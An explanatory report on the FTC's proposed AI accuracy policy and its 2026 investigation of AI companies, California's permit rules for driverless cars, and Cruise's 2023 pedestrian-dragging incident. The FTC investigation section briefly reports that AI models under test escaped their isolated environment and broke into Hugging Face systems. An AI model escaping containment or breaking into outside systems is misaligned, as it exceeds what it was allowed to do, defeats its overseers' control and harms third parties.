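But the FTC itself describes an easy solution. The developer can tell the employer, prominently and more than once, that the system ignores employment gaps and why. Nothing in the example stops it from doing that, so it can obey both laws. The laws would conflict only if Colorado required the change and also forbade the developer to reveal it.

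The example also shows why "accuracy" is a difficult standard. If the system had learned from managers prejudiced against mothers to penalize gaps, ignoring the gaps might improve its predictions. The FTC would then be treating an improvement as a distortion, unless it could show that employers expected the prejudice to remain.

As evidence of what users expect, the FTC points out that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). People may do this because they trust the answers or because they are in a hurry, and the figure does not show what they believe about how the developer trained the model.

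### The objections

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that Congress has repeatedly declined to. It also argues that, under the FTC's test, a company that ignores state law is more likely to be deceiving consumers than one that adjusts its model to comply, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination.

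That is a good answer to the idea that compliance is inherently deceptive, though an employer might know that developers generally obey the law and still not know that this one had changed its rankings. EPIC goes further, arguing that discrimination by algorithm is itself unfair under Section 5. It cites Rite Aid, but the face recognition charge in that case did not depend on racial bias.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, objected mainly on free speech grounds in a joint comment with two other advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. The groups say there is no neutral version of a model for a developer to return to (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). After its first stage of training, a language model predicts text and is not much use for anything else. Developers then train it further to answer questions,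 often by asking people which of several answers they prefer. Every such choice puts somebody's judgment into the model. The three groups compare this to editing a newspaper, and ask readers to imagine an agency that made newspapers print a disclaimer whenever the agency thought ideology had outweighed accuracy.

They also think the FTC is taking a political side. Its examples of distortion include correcting supposed "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". They warn that a later commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate science, which they would also oppose. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument works against a company that advertises its chatbot as politically neutral after training it to favor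 one party. It is much weaker when the only "statement" is an expectation that the FTC attributes to users. Ferguson's warning about speech in the Rytr case is hard to reconcile with this part of the proposal.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) considers the FTC's proposal too vague to guide companies and finds no good basis for preemption, even though the research group is wary of regulation and agrees that uniform national policies may work better than a patchwork of state laws. Courts have never held that the FTC Act leaves states no room to regulate advertising and consumer protection. ICLE also knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with the act, and it doubts that these laws frustrate the act's purposes. The last point is the most open to argument, since the FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes they would find hard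 to disclose fully. But this looks more like a reason for clear disclosure rules than for discarding the state's law.

ICLE also checked what AI companies promise. OpenAI says accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. These warnings weaken the claim that the companies have guaranteed accurate answers. They do not refute the FTC's theory, because a user warned about mistakes would still not know if the developer had deliberately aimed for something other than accuracy. Most of the warnings are also buried in terms of service.

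The FTC has not adopted the statement, which would only be guidance even in final form. At the end of August 2026, its Federal Register notice still described the statement as proposed and gave no effective date, and the agency has not announced a final version since.

### The investigation of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their products posed to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also looking at METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

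By then the main worry had shifted from false statements about professors to AI safety. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the FTC's investigation began before that disclosure, but the incident and others like it made the subject urgent. Ferguson also accused the companies of frightening the public to get regulations that would keep out smaller competitors.

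On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, over twice the length of the 2023 demand. The agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

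The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case. If a company told the public that it tested its models securely, and its own records show otherwise, the FTC could take the approach it took with DoNotPay. An unfairness case over the escapes would be newer. The models were unreleased, so no customer had bought them, and the first victim was another company. The FTC would have to show a substantial injury to consumers, perhaps to people whose data was on the systems that the models broke into. The reasoning in the Rytr decision would not protect the developers, though, because that case concerned possible misuse by Rytr's customers, whereas OpenAI was running these tests itself.

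On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to a spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day, and had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC has not publicly charged any company in the investigation.

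## California's permits for driverless cars

California makes companies get permission before they put driverless cars on the road, whereas the FTC mostly acts after a product has reached the public. Since September 2014, a company has needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads. It needs further permits to operate the car without a person in the driver's seat and to offer the car to the public. To carry passengers for money, it must also apply to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger services such as limousines and Uber.

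### What counts as autonomous

California law defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology can drive it without active physical control or monitoring by a person. To apply this definition, the DMV uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. The scale grades systems by how they divide the driving between machine and person.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
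|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in briefly, as emergency braking does | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if something fails | Nothing, in those conditions |
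| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The DMV requires permits for cars at automation levels 3 to 5 but not at level 2, which is why Tesla could sell its driver-assistance software without one.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee had to watch them constantly. On that reading, almost no test car would need a permit, since companies test cars that they cannot yet trust to drive unsupervised. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber took them to Arizona. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), monitoring by an employee does not affect whether a car is classified as autonomous.

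### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes safety standards for vehicles under a 1966 statute. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, but it can order a recall if a car is defective. States license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic laws. This division made sense when the car and the driver were separate. In a driverless car, the software is part of the vehicle but also does the driving, and until recently the federal standards included almost nothing about how well it drove.

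Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA expects eventually to identify driving skills that it can assess with objective, repeatable tests, according to the Office of Management and Budget. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that in June the agency also proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars. A binding federal standard for automated driving could preempt parts of California's system, but NHTSA has not yet adopted one.

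In the meantime, NHTSA's main source of information has been an order to report crashes. The agency served the order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers systems at levels 2 to 5 and applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) cites the agency's "broad information gathering authority" under the 1966 act.

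Under NHTSA's standing general order, companies at first had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, led to a tow or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to update the report within ten days, according to FleetOwner. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, in force from May 2023. According to NHTSA, companies have had five days even for a death since the June 2025 version. The agency acknowledges that companies sometimes reported level 2 systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. The order does not collect miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone.

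California's cities have little power over driverless cars. They can close a street for a festival, but they cannot license the cars or limit how many operate. A company must notify a city in writing before it begins driverless testing there. The city can object, but the company does not need its consent.

### A law that Google wanted

Before 2012, California neither banned nor specifically regulated autonomous vehicles, and Google had already driven its test cars hundreds of thousands of miles. State Senator Alex Padilla's bill, *SB 1298* (California Legislature, 2012), gave this testing a clear legal basis and put conditions on it. The Senate gave final approval by 33 votes to none (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History*, 2012). Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on September 25 at Google's headquarters, with Google executives beside him (Automotive Fleet, 2012).

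The act, now section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, set a few conditions itself. To test a car, a company needed one of its employees or contractors in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once, and $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. For any other use, the company had to apply to the DMV and certify, among other things, that a person could easily switch the technology off, that the car would warn of a failure, and that it could stop by itself if nobody responded.

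Padilla's act required the DMV to approve an application if the company's information and testing satisfied the department that the cars were "safe to operate on public roads". The act did not define "safe", so the DMV, which had spent decades testing human drivers, had to decide for itself whether software could drive safely.

The DMV was supposed to finish its rules by January 1, 2015. Its rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, but its rules for driverless testing and public use did not take effect until April 2018. A December 2015 draft would have required a licensed driver in every car, ruling out the vehicle without a steering wheel that Google was developing. The department dropped that requirement from the final rules.

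### One company, three permits

Suppose a start-up called Heron buys 12 electric cars to run a taxi service in Oakland, and installs its own sensors and software in them. That makes it a "manufacturer" under the act, even though another company built the cars. At the end of 2023, it would have needed the following permits from the DMV.

To test with a driver, Heron must first try the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it plans to use, and reasonably conclude that they are safe there. It must also show the DMV that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own net worth. The application costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and 20 test drivers, plus $50 for the next batch, so Heron pays $3,650 for its 12 cars and 24 drivers. The permit lasts two years. Each driver must have held a license for three years, have a nearly clean record with no drunk-driving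 conviction in the past ten years, and complete Heron's training. Members of the public may ride along, but Heron can't charge them.

Heron needs a second permit to test cars with no one in the driver's seat. It must certify that its technology is at level 4 or 5, and that the cars meet federal standards or have an exemption from NHTSA. It also has to monitor the cars constantly and maintain a link that lets a remote operator talk to passengers. Heron tells the DMV its "operational design domain", the conditions in which its system can drive. This might be certain Oakland streets, at up to 35 miles per hour, except in thick fog. It sends the city a list of those streets, with the dates and hours of testing and the number of cars. It also gives police and firefighters a plan that explains how to reach the remote operator, make sure that the autonomous mode is off, and move a stalled car.

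The third permit is for deployment, which means letting the public use the cars, or charging for them, outside a testing program. Heron has to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their domain, that it designed them to obey traffic law, and that they save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. It must maintain the $5 million in coverage. It also submits a summary of its testing, with the miles driven, the methods used, and every collision that resulted from operating the test cars and either hurt someone or did more than $1,000 in damage. Finally, Heron certifies that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied that the cars are safe. The permit costs $3,275 and does not expire. Heron must get an amendment before entering another city or raising the cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

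The rules did not include a driving test, a minimum number of miles or a maximum crash rate. Much of the application consisted of the company's own promises, although Heron would have signed its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV could refuse a permit if the testing did not satisfy it, but outsiders had no clear way of knowing how much testing was enough.

### A separate permit for passengers

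DMV permits would let Heron's cars drive, but not run as a taxi service. Heron would need authority for that from the CPUC, which created two pilot programs for free rides in 2018 and two programs for paid rides in November 2020.

| CPUC program | DMV permit the company needs | Driver in the car? | Can it charge fares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Yes | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | No |
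| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | No | Yes |

Heron would need the same basic permit as a limousine company and would have to send trip data to the CPUC every quarter. For the paid programs, it would also have to submit a passenger safety plan covering matters such as how a rider alone in a car could get help. The commissioners vote on applications for paid driverless service.

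Under this split, the DMV judges whether the car can drive safely, and the CPUC judges whether passengers will be safe in it. Neither review quite covers a car that stops in front of a fire engine without hurting anyone. San Francisco officials made this complaint repeatedly before the CPUC voted in August 2023 to expand paid driverless service in the city.

### What the state learns from reports

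A company with a testing permit had ten days to report any collision that resulted from its car's operation and damaged property or hurt someone. Ordinary drivers in California have to report a collision to the DMV only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds $1,000. The companies' reports therefore include scraped bumpers that a human driver would not have had to report, so a direct comparison with human crash rates would be unfair to the companies.

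The duty to report collisions also ended too soon, because it covered only cars operating under testing permits. Once Heron deployed its cars, the DMV's rules required it only to pass on the safety defect reports it had to file with NHTSA. The state itself therefore collected less information just as the cars began to serve the public.

Companies testing the cars also had to record disengagements, which are switches out of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires a person to take over. In a driverless car, a disengagement means turning the technology off for safety. Each January, the companies reported the cause of every disengagement, the type of road, and who or what initiated it, along with how many miles each car had driven.

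Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported 292 disengagements over 2,325,843 miles for the year to November 2021:

2,325,843 miles ÷ 292 disengagements ≈ 7,965 miles per disengagement

That is about 0.13 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The year before, Waymo had reported 21 over 628,839 miles, or about 0.033 per 1,000 miles. The rate almost quadrupled, but probably not because the technology got worse. Waymo had moved much of its testing into San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs.

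Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, reported 21 disengagements over 876,105 miles in the same year that Waymo reported 292. Cruise's rate of one every 41,719 miles was five times better than Waymo's, yet the DMV suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.

Part of the problem is the definition, which leaves the company to decide whether safety required a test driver to take over, for example when a cyclist wobbled. Some companies replayed such moments in a simulator and left out those the car would apparently have handled. A company that told its drivers to intervene at the slightest doubt would be testing more carefully than one that told them to wait, but its figures would look worse. The public also used the figures to rank companies, which gave companies a reason to drive more miles in easy conditions.

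Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and a car can crash without disengaging, for example when the software fails to detect a problem. The written causes in the reports are more useful. If Heron's drivers keep taking over at the same kind of junction, the DMV can ask what Heron has done about it.

### How a company loses its permit

The DMV could suspend or revoke a testing permit if the company's coverage lapsed, if it broke the rules, or if anything it did or failed to do made its testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". The DMV could also do this to a driverless testing permit if the cars operated outside their approved domain. The department normally had to give 15 days' notice, but had to act immediately if people on the road were in danger.

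For a deployment permit, the notice was normally 30 days, and the grounds included misleading information in the application. The DMV could suspend the permit at once in several situations, most importantly if the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology or if the cars' performance showed they were not safe for the public. It could also do so if there was an open NHTSA recall of the self-driving technology, but only for the cars the recall covered.

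A company could ask for a hearing within five days of an immediate suspension, and the DMV had to hold it within 21 days of the request. The cars stayed off the road in the meantime. To return them to the road, the company had to show the DMV that it had fixed the problem.

These powers were strong but blunt. The rules provided no fines and no formal way to impose a smaller penalty, such as keeping the cars off the road at rush hour. A regulator that can only ignore a problem or shut down a business may well wait too long. Making misrepresentation a ground for using these powers partly made up for this, because it gave companies a reason to be candid with an agency that depended on what they told it.

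### Arizona, Texas and the case for fewer rules

Arizona took the opposite approach. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars, and companies did not need a special permit. From March 2018 a company that wanted to run cars with nobody inside had to send the state a statement that they met federal standards, would obey traffic law and could stop safely after a failure. Under a 2017 Texas law, a driverless car needed registration, insurance, a data recorder and the ability to obey traffic law, but no permit. Texas cities could not add rules of their own. (Texas has since changed course, and in 2025 its legislature required state authorization for commercial driverless services.)

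The main argument for permits is that other people on the road never agreed to take part in the test. Without permits, a state may first learn of a defect when someone is hurt. Supporters often point to what happened after Uber moved its cars to Arizona. In March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The employee in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone.

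The crash is weaker evidence for requiring permits than it seems. Uber had met the California DMV's requirements and obtained a permit in March 2017, and California also relied on test drivers to pay attention. Ducey suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash. Permits would have helped most by giving Arizona regular information about Uber's testing beforehand, although a disengagement report would probably not have revealed that a driver was watching her phone.

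Supporters of lighter rules argue that slow permits also lead to deaths if driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, nearly all of them in crashes that involve only human drivers. The crashes that earlier permits would have prevented get no publicity. Supporters add that a company in Texas still faced lawsuits and federal recalls.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. No company could do that in testing. This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety before deployment, but it is also a reason why a permit system should let fleets grow in stages while somebody collects good data.

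The driverless car industry stayed in California despite the permit requirements, and both Waymo and Cruise were running driverless cars in San Francisco by 2023. But the DMV would not approve any vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds or more, even for testing, and companies developing driverless trucks did much of their work in Texas.

### The rules of 2026

On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted thoroughly revised rules, which it called the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules end the ban on heavy trucks, as Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reported, although driverless trucks still may not carry oversize loads, bulk liquids or household goods. They must also generally stay off local streets with speed limits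 of 25 miles per hour or less, unless those streets are on a direct route between places such as depots. Kodiak Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, welcomed the rules, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The Teamsters union had wanted a person in every heavy truck. In 2023 and 2024, the legislature passed bills to require this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

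The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires companies to complete a minimum number of test miles. Heron would have to drive 50,000 miles with test drivers before it could apply to test without them, then 50,000 driverless miles before it could apply to deploy. A truck company needs 500,000 miles at each stage, and can drive up to 400,000 of them in other states if it gives California the same data about them.

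The 50,000-mile requirement can keep out companies that are plainly not ready, but it cannot show that a car drives as well as a person. Heron's 12 cars would meet it in six weeks if each drove 100 miles a day. Even if they had no crashes, Heron could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a crash rate worse than one every 16,700 miles, because a car with that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the worst rate that Heron could not rule out is about 30 times theirs.

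The DMV therefore also requires a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Heron would have to describe the likely hazards, how it tested for them, how it handles failed tests, how quickly its remote staff can respond and how it investigates incidents. The DMV may have outside experts review the argument. A safety case suits the problem better than a mileage count because the company has to explain why its evidence is sufficient. It is also harder for the DMV to judge, because the DMV has to recognize a bad argument from a company that knows far more about the technology.

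Monthly reports have replaced the annual disengagement report. In them, a company testing with drivers must list every time a driver took over because a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. The company may no longer leave out events that looked harmless in a simulation. Companies still have to judge what counts as a malfunction, so their rates may be no easier to compare. The new reports on hard braking depend much less on judgment. During testing on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or higher, a company must report whenever the system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second.

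The DMV also closed the gap in its information about deployed cars. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to give the state the crash reports they owe NHTSA, during deployment as well as testing. If NHTSA cancels its order, the June 2025 version continues to apply in California. If NHTSA weakens the order instead, the deployment rules seem to let companies follow the weaker version. Every quarter, companies must also report miles driven and, for level 4 and 5 cars, each time one stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to drive or retrieve it. For each stop, they must state how long the car was there and whether it blocked a fire station, an emergency scene or a railroad track.

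The DMV now has penalties short of suspension. It can shrink a company's fleet, limit where or when it operates, or require a person in the car again. It can also send a company a "preliminary information notice" demanding facts about an incident (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). A company that fails to answer can lose its permit.

Other changes carry out AB 1777, a 2024 state law that took effect on July 1, 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This is the first real power over driverless cars that California has given its local officials, though it applies only in emergencies. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles,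 NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference.

In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Texas had avoided this problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under its traffic laws. California's AB 1777 instead lets an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

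The notice carries no fine, but Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, did not think this mattered much. He told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that keeping count of the notices might be enough to change its behavior. He considered what happens after a notice more important. The DMV can then demand the car's sensor data and video, and can restrict or suspend the permit if it finds an unreasonable risk. But the rules do not set a number of notices at which it must act.

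## Cruise: a collision, a withheld fact and a suspended permit

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Eleven weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. A Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company had not pointed this out when it briefed the DMV the next day.

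### The August vote

Cruise could already charge for driverless rides, but only in parts of the city and between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to CPUC (2023). Both companies could give free driverless rides across the city at any time. The vote let them charge for these rides, which gave them a reason to run many more cars. Three days earlier, Waymo had told the commission that it operated 250 cars in San Francisco, and Cruise had said it operated 100 by day and 300 at night, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). The commission set no limit on either fleet.

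City officials were mainly worried about cars that stopped in the wrong place. Callers to 911 reported 92 unplanned stops between May 29 and December 31, 2022, most of them by Cruise cars, according to CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023). Cruise cars had also blocked buses and light rail, run over a fire hose and driven into an emergency scene. The fire department had publicly reported 55 incidents involving robotaxis in a year and a half, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that her crews could not attend to a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw", according to California Globe. The city wanted the commission to keep Cruise's paid driverless service out of downtown and rush hour, let the fleet grow in steps, and publish data that had been public only in redacted form.

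Cruise mostly argued that the city had come to the wrong agency. It said the DMV was responsible for how well the cars drove and the city for enforcing traffic law, while the CPUC only had to decide whether Cruise's passenger safety plan met the requirements. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, later objected in its request for a rehearing that the city lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against these cars. Cruise also defended its record after a crash with a fire truck that August, saying its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in seven months, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Cruise's supporters included organizations of blind and disabled people, who hoped the cars would let them travel independently.

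The majority accepted most of Cruise's argument. In its resolution, the CPUC called the stops concerning but described the city's evidence as "anecdotes", and declined to narrow an operating area the DMV had approved. It noted that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its driverless deployment permit, none causing injury. The city had calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury crashes much more often than human drivers. The commission rejected the calculation because it compared Cruise's crash rate over about 790,000 miles of city driving with a national average for all kinds of road.

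The criticism was fair, but the same lack of data also weakened the commission's statement that Cruise had a good safety record. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted with the majority, acknowledged that the agency could not yet compare the cars with human drivers. Genevieve Shiroma, the only commissioner to vote no, wanted more information first.

The next day, ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach and caused a traffic jam. On August 17 a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated, Quartz reported. The DMV had no formal power to require this, but it could threaten to suspend Cruise's permits, and Cruise agreed.

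### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

Cruise was still operating under that cap on October 2. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed that night's collision for the company in a review that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Market Street. The Cruise car was in the right lane. Ahead of them, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

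| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan, which has carried her on its hood and roof | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
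| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel sensors triggers an immediate stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet from its first stop | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly until the first impact, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for where a collision might throw her.

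Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane 21.5 feet ahead. People usually need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent also thought that the car might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This seems inconsistent with its own figures, which imply that the car would have stopped in time if it had started braking at any point in the two seconds after that impact.

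The car's response was clearly worse than a careful driver's would have been. The software detected a collision and used its last tracking data to infer which part of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, picked up only the woman's raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one.

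Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, especially in a city that had complained for months about Cruise cars stopped in traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

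A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to set off its traction control. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction. Without that, it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block before pulling over. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating".

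### What Cruise knew and whom it told

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise's executives spent much of the night trying to correct this with a short video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Matt Wood, an engineering director, told colleagues on Slack that the Cruise car had apparently moved with her underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting that more than 100 employees were invited to or attended. By 6:28 a.m. they also had a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

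Cruise and General Motors later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise made public in January 2024, describes a plan to play the full video at each meeting, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What it left out |
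|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, October 3, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept freezing, then a full copy at 1:40 p.m. | The dragging, both in the meeting and in written reports on October 3 and 10 |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol, October 3, 11:30 a.m. | The full video with glitches, according to most of the Cruise staff present; a video that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV | Any explanation that the car had moved again with the woman underneath |
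| CPUC, October 3, about 12:30 p.m. | A summary by phone; Cruise's employee says he offered the video, but the CPUC's analyst says he did not | The second movement |
| City transport, police and fire officials, October 3, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, as many as six times, with no technical trouble | Nothing about the movement once officials asked |
| Journalists, October 3 | A 21-second video ending before the second movement, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately after impact | The dragging |

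The city officials noticed the second movement on their own, and Cruise's staff confirmed it when asked. Two of the Cruise employees in that meeting were seeing the full video for the first time, and one of them described the moment the car moved again as a "jolt of lightning". On October 6 *Forbes* published what seems to have been the first public report of the dragging, based on an interview with Aaron Peskin, a city politician.

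The DMV received its own copy of the full video on October 13, after asking for it. Cruise sent one to the CPUC on October 19, with a written answer saying that the car had tried to pull out of its lane but not that it had dragged anyone.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and showed it to city officials on the same day as the DMV meeting. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to share the video with other agencies that might pass it on.

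This makes a deliberate plan to conceal the dragging unlikely, but staff may still have hoped that nobody would ask. Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer had called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had prepared an answer in case it came up. Two interviewees recalled hearing that an employee at the DMV meeting was relieved afterward, and one of them remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and an examination of Wood's computer did not establish which video the DMV had seen.

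The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse because a bad internet connection could not explain the omission. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Cruise reviewed it and changed the wording about how the Nissan had thrown the woman, but did not add the dragging. The paralegal filed the second report without legal review, stating that there were no updates. Cruise's lawyers added the dragging only in the third report, on November 3, after General Motors pressed them.

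Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report, thought Cruise had probably been more open than most major technology companies would have been. He saw the affair as a clash between the habits of that industry and those of safety-critical industries. That may explain the staff's behavior, but Cruise had chosen a business in which a regulator needed to know about a defect before another car met the same situation.

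### The DMV's grounds

On October 24 the DMV issued two orders. Two of its four legal grounds concerned the car and two concerned the company.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's deployment permit under the department's power to suspend permits at once when a company's vehicles are "not safe for the public's operation". The department acted because a Cruise car had moved with a pedestrian underneath, which increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. In the second order, on driverless testing, it found immediate suspension necessary for public safety because Cruise's test cars might respond in the same way.

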